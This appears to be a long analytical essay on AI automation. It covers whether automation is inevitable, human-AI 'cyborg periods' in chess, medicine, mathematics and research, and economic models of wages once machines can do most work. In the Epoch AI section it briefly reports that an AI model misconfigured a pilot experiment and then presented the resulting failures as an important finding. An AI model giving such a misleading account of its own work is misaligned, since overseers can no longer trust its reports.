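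Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for individual users. Drago argues that nobody would need to recruit for something inevitable. That isn't quite fair, because someone in 1830 could have believed that railways were inevitable and still needed to hire people to lay the track.

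Human cloning is the strongest example of restraint in the dispute. Barnett and colleagues accept it as a real counterexample, since scientists have probably had the means for about a generation and nobody has developed it. They attribute this to the decades a clone would take to give anyone an advantage. That explanation is plausible, for the same reason that embryo selection is slow to affect a race with AI, but it also means that the ban on cloning has never had to withstand much competition.

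The American government failed to restrict encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition to limit its export, and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decode messages. The policy collapsed within about five years because encryption was useful immediately, anyone could copy the software, and people abroad had no reason to obey American rules.

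AI's benefits resemble those of encryption more than those of cloning, because a firm can get them the same day. A trained model is also easy to copy. But training a leading model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than a program on a laptop. An agreement to limit the training of new models is therefore more likely to work than trying to recall models people have already downloaded, at least until training becomes cheap.

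Drago's most damaging criticism is that the claim of inevitability is hard to test. Barnett and colleagues say that nobody can forgo a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages. If people do forgo one, supporters of the claim can always reply that its advantages weren't overwhelming. The claim would be more useful if they listed in advance which technologies it covered. They could reasonably include AI, but they have very few past cases of a technology that can do nearly everything.

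Kulveit objects that the essay leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating. People coordinate badly now, but a civilisation that coordinated well could choose among the technologies open to it. This is a reason to improve coordination, although it doesn't show that people can do so before AI overtakes them.

Even when a general technology is hard to avoid, people often decide what form it takes. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the success of electric refrigerators over gas ones to the electricity industry's influence rather than necessity. Parliament settled a long dispute over the width of British railway tracks by law in 1846. Whether AI answers to its users or can act without them is the same kind of decision, though a far more important one.

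Timing matters as well. Death is inevitable, but it still matters whether it comes at 30 or 90. Even if full automation is certain eventually, another twenty years could give people time to secure an income and a say in what happens. Barnett and colleagues would answer that delay does harm, because automation might produce cures for people who are ill now. That is a serious reason for speed, but weighing the harms and benefits of delay only makes sense if people have some control over the date.

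### Changing what competition rewards

Competition favours whatever does best under the rules in force. In the nineteenth century, British shipowners could make more money by overloading their ships, and careful owners lost business to reckless ones. Parliament then required ships to carry a line showing how low they could safely sit in the water. Owners went on competing, but no longer by overloading their ships. Britain later applied the rule to foreign ships in its ports, and an international convention followed in 1930.

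Laws could change the competition over AI in a similar way. A tax on AI would make human workers relatively cheaper, and a requirement for human approval would keep people involved in important decisions. But if officials had only three seconds to sign each decision, the requirement would preserve their jobs as a formality and would not give anyone control.

If every citizen held shares in AI firms, people could have an income after their labour had lost its value. The shares would also give them some influence, but couldn't replace political power, because people would still depend on courts and governments to protect their ownership. A government that no longer needed its citizens might cancel the shares as easily as a pension.

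Agreements between countries matter most where a national law would just send the work abroad. They don't need to include every country. A small state without advanced chips can't overtake the rest by refusing to sign, but the United States or China could. If an agreement left out either one, that country would have a strong reason to go ahead alone, and the others would have a strong reason to abandon the agreement.

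## Whether people keep adding value when paired with machines

Competition removes people from a task only when machines do at least as well without them, and fields reach that point at very different times. In 2023, Kulveit and the researcher Rose Hadshar proposed dividing the history of each field into three periods. In the human period, people outperform AI, though AI may start to help a little. In the cyborg period, each has strengths the other lacks, so people and AI working together outperform either alone. In the AI period, people contribute almost nothing or make the result worse.

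When they wrote, Kulveit and Hadshar put chess, Go and shogi in the AI period. They thought that visual art, programming and trading were arguably in the cyborg period, that global supply chains had been there for decades, and that running a company was still in the human period. A field can skip the cyborg period, and some fields may never leave it. Licklider, by contrast, had expected a single interim period for thinking in general.

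Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that automating some fields before others could be very valuable, though they doubt that anyone can predict the order well. If AI took over AI research while diplomats still negotiated much as they did in 1990, machines would improve very quickly, but governments would have no better way of agreeing on limits. If AI helped with negotiation first, governments might reach an agreement before the research sped up.

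### Why a short cyborg period could be decisive

Kulveit and Hadshar think cyborg periods may be so short that they feel like crises, but expect them to matter more than the time before or after. Teams of people and AI can do things nobody could do before, so they have more influence over what happens next. They can also see much better what very advanced AI will be like, which makes this a good time to work on its safety. The main decisions about whether to deploy powerful systems will probably come during these periods too. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course.

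The extra power can also do harm. Kulveit and Hadshar mention that it could increase inequality between people or make dangerous projects easier. The term "cyborg" covers a criminal with a good AI system as well as a safety researcher with one.

Their last point, that it may become too late, is more convincing for society as a whole than for any one field. A hospital that regretted relying on AI to read its scans could ask radiologists to take over again. But radiologists who hadn't read a scan for ten years would be out of practice, and there might be no younger ones, so reliance on AI could become hard to reverse even in one field.

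### A toy model of the three periods

Simple arithmetic can produce all three periods. Suppose a person produces 100 units of work a year. A machine starts at 10 units and doubles its output every year. A team produces the sum of the two, minus the cost of working together. That cost is 50 units for explaining the work, plus a tenth of the machine's output for checking it. If M is the machine's output, the team produces:

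100 + M − (50 + 0.1M) = 50 + 0.9M

| Year | Person alone | Machine alone | Team | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 59 | Person |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 68 | Person |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 86 | Person |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 122 | Team |
| 4 | 100 | 160 | 194 | Team |
| 5 | 100 | 320 | 338 | Team |
| 6 | 100 | 640 | 626 | Machine |
| 7 | 100 | 1,280 | 1,202 | Machine |

The team outproduces the person once the machine's output passes about 56 units, and the machine alone outproduces the team once its own output passes 500. The person's output never falls, but by year 6 working together uses up 114 units, more than the 100 the person produces.

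Whether the AI period ever comes depends on how much output the team loses to checking. If the team lost only the fixed 50 units, it would produce M + 50 and always beat the machine, so the AI period would never come. This might happen if a computer could check the work with almost no loss of output. But in year 10 the machine would produce 10,240 units by itself, and the person would add less than half a percent. The cyborg period could therefore last forever and still leave people with very little to do.

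If explaining the work reduced the team's output by 90 units instead of 50, the field would go from the human period to the AI period without a cyborg period between them. The team would produce 82 units in year 3, when the person alone produces 100, and 154 in year 4, when the machine alone produces 160.

A team can do worse than its machine if the person doesn't know when to accept the machine's answer. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, and a person catches that mistake but also wrongly overrules 1% of the correct answers. The team then makes about ten mistakes instead of one. This example answers an objection to the model, that a team should never do worse than its machine because the person can always accept whatever the machine suggests.

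Even a person who does no harm has to be worth the money. Kulveit has suggested asking how a project with a fixed budget should split it between people and AI. If the best choice is to spend everything on computing, the field has in practice reached the AI period.

### Chess and Go

For a while, teams of people and computers had an advantage in chess over computers alone. Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, played a match the next year in which both players could consult a computer. A 2005 online tournament allowed any combination of players and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were skilled at deciding which program to trust and which moves to examine further. The programs of the time calculated very well but often misjudged slow, strategic positions,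 so people could still correct them.

The advantage faded because the programs stopped making mistakes that people could recognise. Stockfish now has an estimated rating above 3,500, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. On the chess rating scale, a player rated 600 points below an opponent should score about 3% of the available points. The comparison is rough because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents, but a person who overrules a program that much stronger will usually be wrong.

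Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers, makes the end of the cyborg period harder to date. Most games between the best players are now draws, so it is hard to tell whether people still contribute. Kulveit guesses that more computing power could replace whatever a top player adds, which would put chess in the AI period for most practical purposes.

Chess may exaggerate how soon people stop being useful. Nobody can do better than perfect play, so as programs approach it, a person has less and less to improve. Medicine and physics have no such limit in sight. The rules of chess also never change, which gives a machine unlimited practice at exactly the task it will face.

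Go changed much faster. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional player without a handicap, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat a team of five Chinese professionals who could discuss their moves. Kulveit and Hadshar count Go among the games that went through a cyborg period, but it can't have lasted long, because it took perhaps two years for programs that were too weak to help a champion to improve so much that a champion's help was no longer useful.

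In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by slowly surrounding its stones, which the program did not detect. He had no computer help during the games, but researchers had discovered the weakness by training another program to look for it. So even when a field is in the AI period on average, a person can still help in rare situations, provided somebody knows what to look for.

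### Experiments that tested people, machines and teams

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a review in 2024 combining 106 experiments that had measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

Adding the AI usually improved the result when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding people usually made the result worse when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the team 69%. The people who were good at the task also seem to have been good at judging when to trust the AI. Teams did better on creative tasks, such as writing,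 than on decisions.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023 and most tested much weaker AI than today's. But if the same pattern holds, and people help mainly when they are better than the machine, cyborg periods should end fairly soon after the machine overtakes them. However, most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn the machine's weaknesses, whereas the amateurs who won the 2005 chess tournament had practised for years.

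A trial of 50 doctors that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024 had a similar result. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the researchers had written the model's instructions carefully, and the cases came as tidy written summaries, whereas a doctor in a clinic first has to get the information from the patient.

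### Breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the best trial of a human-AI team in medicine, which enrolled 105,934 Swedish women in 2021 and 2022. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and it marked suspicious areas. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone.

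| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. On that measure, the trial aimed only to show that AI support was not much worse, which it defined as at most 20% more of these cancers. The data were compatible with an increase of up to 18%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in earlier results from the same trial, radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support and screening found 29% more cancers.

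Breast screening has therefore passed the point in the toy model where the team overtakes the person and the human period ends, at least with this system and these radiologists. The trial can't show how close the field is to the next point, where the machine overtakes the team, because no scan in the trial was read by AI alone. It does show that people can lose work during a cyborg period, since many scans needed one radiologist instead of two.

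It would be hard to justify a trial in which AI alone read the scans of tens of thousands of women. A safer way to learn a good deal would be to run the AI alone on stored scans from women whose later health is known. This method has one serious limitation. If the AI flagged a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, and she stayed well for two years, researchers couldn't be sure whether it had raised a false alarm or found a slow-growing cancer early.

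### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A computer can check whether a mathematical answer is right, however strange the method that produced it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it while working with Claude, the company's AI. Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted the whole proof.

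Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). By his account, Claude took the lead during a single project, as if the cyborg period had begun to give way to the AI period before the work was finished.

Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the team did better than people alone. No one knows whether it also did better than Claude alone would have. Alpöge may have chosen a route that Claude would never have tried, or he may have saved it a few days. No one can tell which from a single success, including Alpöge, who saw only what happened with his help. Mathematicians could find out more by giving some open problems to Claude alone and others to Claude with a good mathematician, then comparing how many each solved for the same money.

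Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky says that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. If he is right, people working in fields with a clear test may get very little warning that their cyborg period is about to end.

Mathematicians want more than a correct proof, though. Nobody can read 17 million lines, and people care about the Riemann hypothesis partly because they hope a proof will explain why it is true. Someone still has to turn the proof into ideas that people can understand. Claude could presumably help with that too, but the only test of an explanation is whether a person understands it.

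### TasteVal and the design of experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can decide which experiments to run, a skill researchers often call taste. They wrote eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model, and recruited 24 experts from places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the models were measured against the best attempt.

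Each researcher, human or AI, described an experiment in words. A separate AI system, the same one for everybody, wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. The researcher then chose the next experiment, continuing for up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Researchers scored higher the less computing they needed to reach a given result. If an expert needed 20 hours of computing and a model needed 10, the model scored 2.

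The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the scores of leading models have doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled about every 15 months, so models have recently improved more in speed than in quality.

The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The study therefore compares a person who has an AI programmer with an AI that has the same programmer. It doesn't test a person and a model choosing the experiments together, which is the combination that matters most for a cyborg period.

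There are signs that a person paired with a model might do well. The best human researchers first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its results varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, seldom repeated an experiment, so it could mistake random variation for progress. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable bundled several changes together and rarely gave up on an idea midway. A person could easily supply these habits, but so could better instructions or the next model.

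The models cost so little that a human partner would have to add a lot to justify the expense. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's run cost $9,123, or about as much as 32 runs by the model. A team that employed an expert throughout would have to beat the best of those 32 runs. A brief expert review is more promising. At the experts' rate of $119 an hour, two hours of advice would cost $238, slightly less than a second run, and would be worth buying if it improved the result more than a second run would.

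Jaffe and Sherburn also made four of the problems less tidy by hiding how they would score the answers. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted these versions, and their scores might have fallen too. But real research seldom comes with a reliable score, and one would expect people to stay useful longest on problems that lack one.

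The study gives little support to the common expectation that originality will be the lasting human contribution. A model classified 540 of the AI researchers' final answers and labeled none as having a truly new component. The human answers had none either. About nine in ten of them followed an existing recipe or combined existing ones, and the rest altered a known method. A contest of 40 computing hours may be too short for anyone to invent much.

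### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has tested whether models could do the jobs of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would have. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

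*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have noticed the mistake in a minute, but without that check the whole experiment was misleading.

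A new round in November tested six models, including two stronger ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

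That last weakness matters for teams. If a model can't recognize when someone else's work is better, it is a poor choice for deciding which draft to publish, and a person who can is still worth having. That person would contribute mainly by checking, which counts only as a drawback in the toy model.

These scores don't prove that people will remain necessary. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. They expect the same to happen with other tasks. The human contribution could disappear quite suddenly after years of gradually rising scores, because a person has plenty to correct when a model meets 82% of the requirements but nothing to correct when it meets them all.

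Neither round tested an employee working with a model, though many people now work this way. Such a test would show whether correcting a model's draft takes less time than starting again.

The Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, has the same gap. Its score is the share of projects on which people judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The record was 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. These scores track how quickly agents are improving on their own. They don't measure whether a freelancer using the same agent would have beaten the agent alone, either on the projects where its work was worse than the professional's or on all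 of them.

### Where people set the goal

In chess, checkmate wins the game whatever anyone thinks of it. In other fields, work is good only if it gives people what they want. An architect can meet every regulation and still design a house the client hates. Machines may become better than any architect at predicting what the client would like, but the client still decides whether the prediction was right.

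People disagree about which research questions are worth asking. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers chose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with their choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimated that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. People have a modest lead over the best model on this test, though they are far from full agreement themselves.

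*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a different standard. It gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 research proposals they produced with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches.

Both tests score a model by how well it matches human choices, so it loses marks whenever it disagrees with people, even if its idea is better. A model that proposed a good experiment in 2025 would have scored badly on it if nobody thought of that experiment in 2026. The tests are a fair measure of whether AI can stand in for the people who now choose research topics, but poor evidence that those people choose well, or that they would still choose better than machines if somebody could score the results.

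Kulveit was unsure whether a field in which AI does all the work and people only state their preferences belongs to the cyborg period or the AI period. I think it belongs to the AI period, because the people are like diners in a restaurant, who influence what the kitchen makes but don't cook. Diners can keep that influence for as long as the restaurant cares about pleasing them, which depends more on money and power than on skill.

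Setting a goal may also give people less control than it seems to. Someone who picks the best of five designs makes a real choice, but only among the five the machine selected. Over time, people's tastes may come to follow what machines offer them, as with the newspaper reporters whose AI assistant steers them towards certain subjects.

### How to tell when a cyborg period has ended

A good test would give the same tasks to people alone, the machine alone, a practised team of both, and the machine with extra computing that costs as much as the person's wages. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of machines. If the team failed to beat the machine with extra computing over several generations, even on unusual cases, the cyborg period would be over. If the team kept the same percentage lead while the machines became much better, that would be strong evidence that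 the period would last.

The toy model shows why the choice of comparison matters. The team's lead over the better of its two members is 22 units in year 3, 34 in year 4 and 18 in year 5, so the first two figures alone would suggest that the partnership was getting stronger. The team's lead over the machine alone falls every year, from 42 to 34 to 18, which gives an earlier warning that the person is adding less. This comparison wasn't possible in the Swedish trial.

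Such a test needs people who know the machine's weaknesses well, because a beginner's failure is weak evidence about what an expert could add. It also needs fresh tasks, because every correction can become training data for the next machine. A person who helps a great deal on the first hundred cases might therefore add nothing by the thousandth. If the team's lead over the machine alone shrank only on kinds of cases that people had already corrected, people could remain useful for as long as new kinds kept appearing.

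Fields where people set the goal need a different kind of test, because a machine can't outscore people when their own judgment is the standard. Researchers could let people change their goal halfway through a project and see whether the machine follows the new goal or persuades them to keep the old one.

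## Whether an economy of capable machines would still pay people

A person may still have a job even if a machine does every task better, because employers compare cost as well as quality. Whether people could keep earning a living therefore depends partly on prices, and economists have modeled how those prices might change.

### Complements and substitutes

Two things are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if one can take the other's place. A bulldozer complements its driver, because an employer will pay more for someone with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. It substitutes for the workers who would otherwise have dug by hand.

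In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that machines have mostly complemented workers for the past two centuries, and that this is why median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. When jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much farther in an hour, air travel grew so much that airlines hired more pilots.

Machines can take over particular tasks and still raise wages overall. Two-stage theorists expect this to stop at some point, and their favourite precedent is the working horse.

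### The working horse

The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840. Railways then replaced the stagecoach on long routes, but they also brought far more freight and passengers to the stations, and horses hauled both the last few miles. Horses also pulled city trams and the new harvesting machines. The number of horses and mules passed 21 million by 1900 and reached about 25 million by 1920.

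Tractors, lorries and cars could do the hauling and ploughing without horses. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left. A horse's feed and stabling were the equivalent of a wage, and a farmer who could plough more cheaply with a tractor had no reason to pay for them. Farmers bred fewer horses and sold many of the old ones for slaughter. Anyone in 1900 who judged by the previous sixty years would have expected horses to prosper, so a long record of machines helping workers is weak evidence that machines will always help them.

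The comparison also fails because horses couldn't buy shares in the companies that replaced them, vote to tax the machines or learn other work such as bookkeeping, and breeders decided how many horses there would be. These differences give people other sources of income and some say in what happens, although the vote may protect them less once the state no longer needs their work. But owning property and voting don't make anyone's labour more useful to an employer, so the comparison is still reasonable for wages, though it is a poor guide to what would happen to people without them.

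### Hanson's growth model

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), produced both halves of the horse's history from one set of equations. Output in the model depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital, and labour has two parts:

L = H + U

H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace a person. At first these machines cost too much to be worth building, so U is zero. Each worker earns a fixed share of output per person, so wages rise as ordinary computers raise that output.

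Once intelligent machines are worth building, investors keep adding them until another one would no longer repay its cost. Human and machine labour are interchangeable in the model, so people earn what the machines earn:

wage = P × (interest rate + rate at which P is falling)

P is the price of a computer. If the interest rate is steady and computers get cheaper at a steady rate, the terms in the brackets stay constant and wages fall exactly as fast as P. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, so wages would too. Meanwhile, economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

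In a more gradual version, machines take over jobs one by one, starting where people have the smallest advantage. The change could still be quick. In Hanson's example, people's advantage is three times as large in some jobs as in others, and machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years. The example assumes that output per person is already growing by 22% a year, a rate no large economy has come near.

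Hanson also assumes that firms can build machines instantly, and he leaves out new kinds of jobs. He mentioned a separate projection, with large uncertainty, that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, which has not happened.

### The wage ceiling

Suppose a machine does the same work as a person and costs $80 an hour. No employer who can get the machine will pay the person more than that. If the machine's cost halves every year, the ceiling on the person's wage falls to $2.50 after five years. At Hanson's slower rate of one halving every two years, this takes ten years.

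The ceiling doesn't affect wages until it falls to what people earn. Someone on $30 an hour would notice nothing for about 17 months, and might get a rise if cheap machines elsewhere in the firm brought in more business. Over the following year, the ceiling would fall from $30 to $15. Steady wages are therefore poor evidence that wages won't fall later.

The $2.50 ceiling on pay also applies only if the machine does the whole job. If every hour of its work needs $10 worth of human checking, the total cost can never drop below $10, and the ceiling after five years is $12.50. Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, so $2.50 might buy much more than it does now. It probably wouldn't buy more housing, because machines can't make more land and the machines' owners may want it too.

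### Korinek and Suh's race

In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), whether people would still be paid depends on how hard their work is for machines. Korinek and Suh divide jobs into tiny tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

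People earn more than the machines that could replace them as long as this condition holds:

share of tasks automated < K ÷ (K + L)

As automation advances, capital, including machines, is spread over more tasks, while labour is concentrated in fewer. Labour is scarce and well paid as long as each human task has less labour than each automated task has capital. Once these amounts are equal, another worker is worth no more than another machine.

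With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens when machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. If the tasks are also very poor substitutes for one another, Korinek and Suh's equations give these results:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

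For most of this history, automation appears to benefit workers greatly. Their wages then fall by about 85% while machines take over less than a tenth of the tasks. Wages end up where they began, although the economy produces eleven times as much as it did at the start.

The table keeps the amount of capital fixed, but in practice automation makes investment more profitable. The extra capital makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh first suppose that there are always harder tasks for people to do. With the values they chose, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Wages collapse if the share of tasks left to people shrinks faster than that, and rise forever if it shrinks more slowly. When it shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by about 2%, much as they have in rich countries over the past century.

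If there is a limit to how hard human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people invest. In a simulation where machines take 20 years to reach the limit, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If machines take five years, wages collapse after about three. A limit seems more realistic in the long run, because a finite brain can't do infinitely difficult tasks.

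In a more hopeful simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first but start to grow again around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. Using a different model, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) also found that wages fall and later recover, but they warn that the recovery could take generations.

The models also differ on what happens after wages collapse. In Hanson's model, wages keep falling because computers keep getting cheaper. In Korinek and Suh's, machines never get cheaper to build, so wages fall to a low level and stay there. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would greatly raise growth and reduce labour's share of income, but could either raise or lower wages. For example, if output grew tenfold, total wages would double if labour's share fell from 60% to 12%, but halve if it fell to 3%.

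### Comparative advantage

Many economists would say that people can always find work, because even someone who is worse at everything is less bad at some things than at others. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain trade between countries.

Suppose a machine can produce 100 designs or 20 meals in an hour, while a person can produce one design or 10 meals. If the person cooks 10 meals, the machine saves half an hour and can produce 50 more designs. It is therefore worth paying the person up to the cost of half an hour of machine time.

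If a machine can do an hour of a person's work in half an hour, and machine time costs $80 an hour, the person can earn a decent wage of $40 an hour. If machine costs halve every year, that wage falls to $1.25 after five years. Comparative advantage guarantees that a person's work is worth something, but that may not be enough to live on. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage over tractors at some tasks, but their work didn't cover the cost of their feed. Comparative advantage protects people best while machines are scarce, for example because chip factories can't keep up with demand.

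### Bottlenecks and new jobs

A job can survive for a long time if machines can do most but not all of it. Brynjolfsson notes that an AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but that the job includes 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. The remaining tasks can become more valuable, because the work can't be finished without them.

This doesn't protect every worker. If a job takes ten hours and machines take over nine of them, each worker can serve ten times as many customers. Employment doesn't fall if demand also grows tenfold, as air travel did for pilots. If demand only triples, the industry needs 70% fewer people. Those who leave will look for work in other human tasks and push down wages there, which is the crowding in Korinek and Suh's model.

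Firms can also remove a bottleneck by redesigning the work around it. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) compares AI to electric motors, which did little for factories until owners changed the layout to suit them. A firm that rebuilds its procedures for AI may drop a step that only a person could do. For example, a bank might no longer need someone to explain its forms if customers' AI systems dealt directly with the bank's.

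Pascual Restrepo considers the very long run in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. He expects machines to take over all bottleneck work, because automating it is most profitable, while people keep some of the supplementary work. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

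Han (2026), in *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work*, argues that new jobs have always replaced lost ones, and that AI will let individuals create their own jobs by giving one person the abilities of a whole team. Han presents no new data, and cites a 2023 forecast that 83 million jobs would be lost and 69 million created within five years. The history is still impressive, since Brynjolfsson reports that about 60% of people work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

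Korinek and Suh regard a new job as a new combination of old mental tasks. Writing instructions for an AI, for example, was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting, reading and judging the result. A machine that could already do all of these tasks could do the new job as soon as it appeared. New jobs therefore help people only while they include something that machines can't do.

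### Demand for people themselves

Some customers want a person even when a machine would do the work just as well. Hanson suggests that being served by a real human might carry status. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Some demand for horses has lasted for a similar reason. The United States still has several million, mostly because people enjoy riding, racing and keeping them.

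A small share of a very rich economy can be a lot of money. In Hanson's example, labour receives 25% of output before the change. If demand for human service keeps that share at 5% rather than zero, wages would first fall to a fifth of their old level. They would then rise with output, which doubles every 27 months, and return to their old level after five to six years.

Whether an economy of capable machines would still pay people depends on what people with money want. They may prefer a machine that is never tired or late, or one so lifelike that they stop caring about the difference. Workers can also buy services from each other, but to get food or electricity from the owners of automated farms and power stations, they need something those owners want. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, wants governments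 to create demand by spending revenue from AI on jobs in care, education and public services. That could employ a great many people, but only while voters had the power to insist on it.

### Living on capital

People could do without wages if they owned enough of the machines. In Hanson's model, income per person can rise rapidly while wages collapse, as long as humans keep a constant share of all capital. But income per person is an average, and people who own no capital don't gain when it rises. Korinek and Suh's main model has the same limitation, because it treats the whole population as one household that owns everything.

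Berg and colleagues assume instead that only capitalists and skilled workers save, and they find that automation raises both growth and inequality. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. A family whose investments grew at that rate would double its wealth about every four years. A family with no savings would miss these returns, and it would have to start saving before wages fell, since most people acquire capital by saving from their wages.

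Governments could share out the income or the machines. Brynjolfsson is wary of relying on this because of what happened with free trade. Economists recommended it on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners became more powerful and didn't compensate them.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" is a situation in which machines have replaced most workers, wealth and power belong to whoever controls the machines, and everyone else has lost the means to change this. The name comes from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Brynjolfsson thinks developers have been too keen to build machines that imitate people and should instead build machines that help people do new things.

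He argues that this would also create more wealth. If the inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the gains since then have come from new products rather than from cheaper versions of old ones.

He thinks firms already automate too much because cutting a wage bill is easier than inventing a product, and American tax law encourages them to do so. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a firm without employees pays no payroll tax. He would remove this advantage, and perhaps tax wages more lightly than capital.

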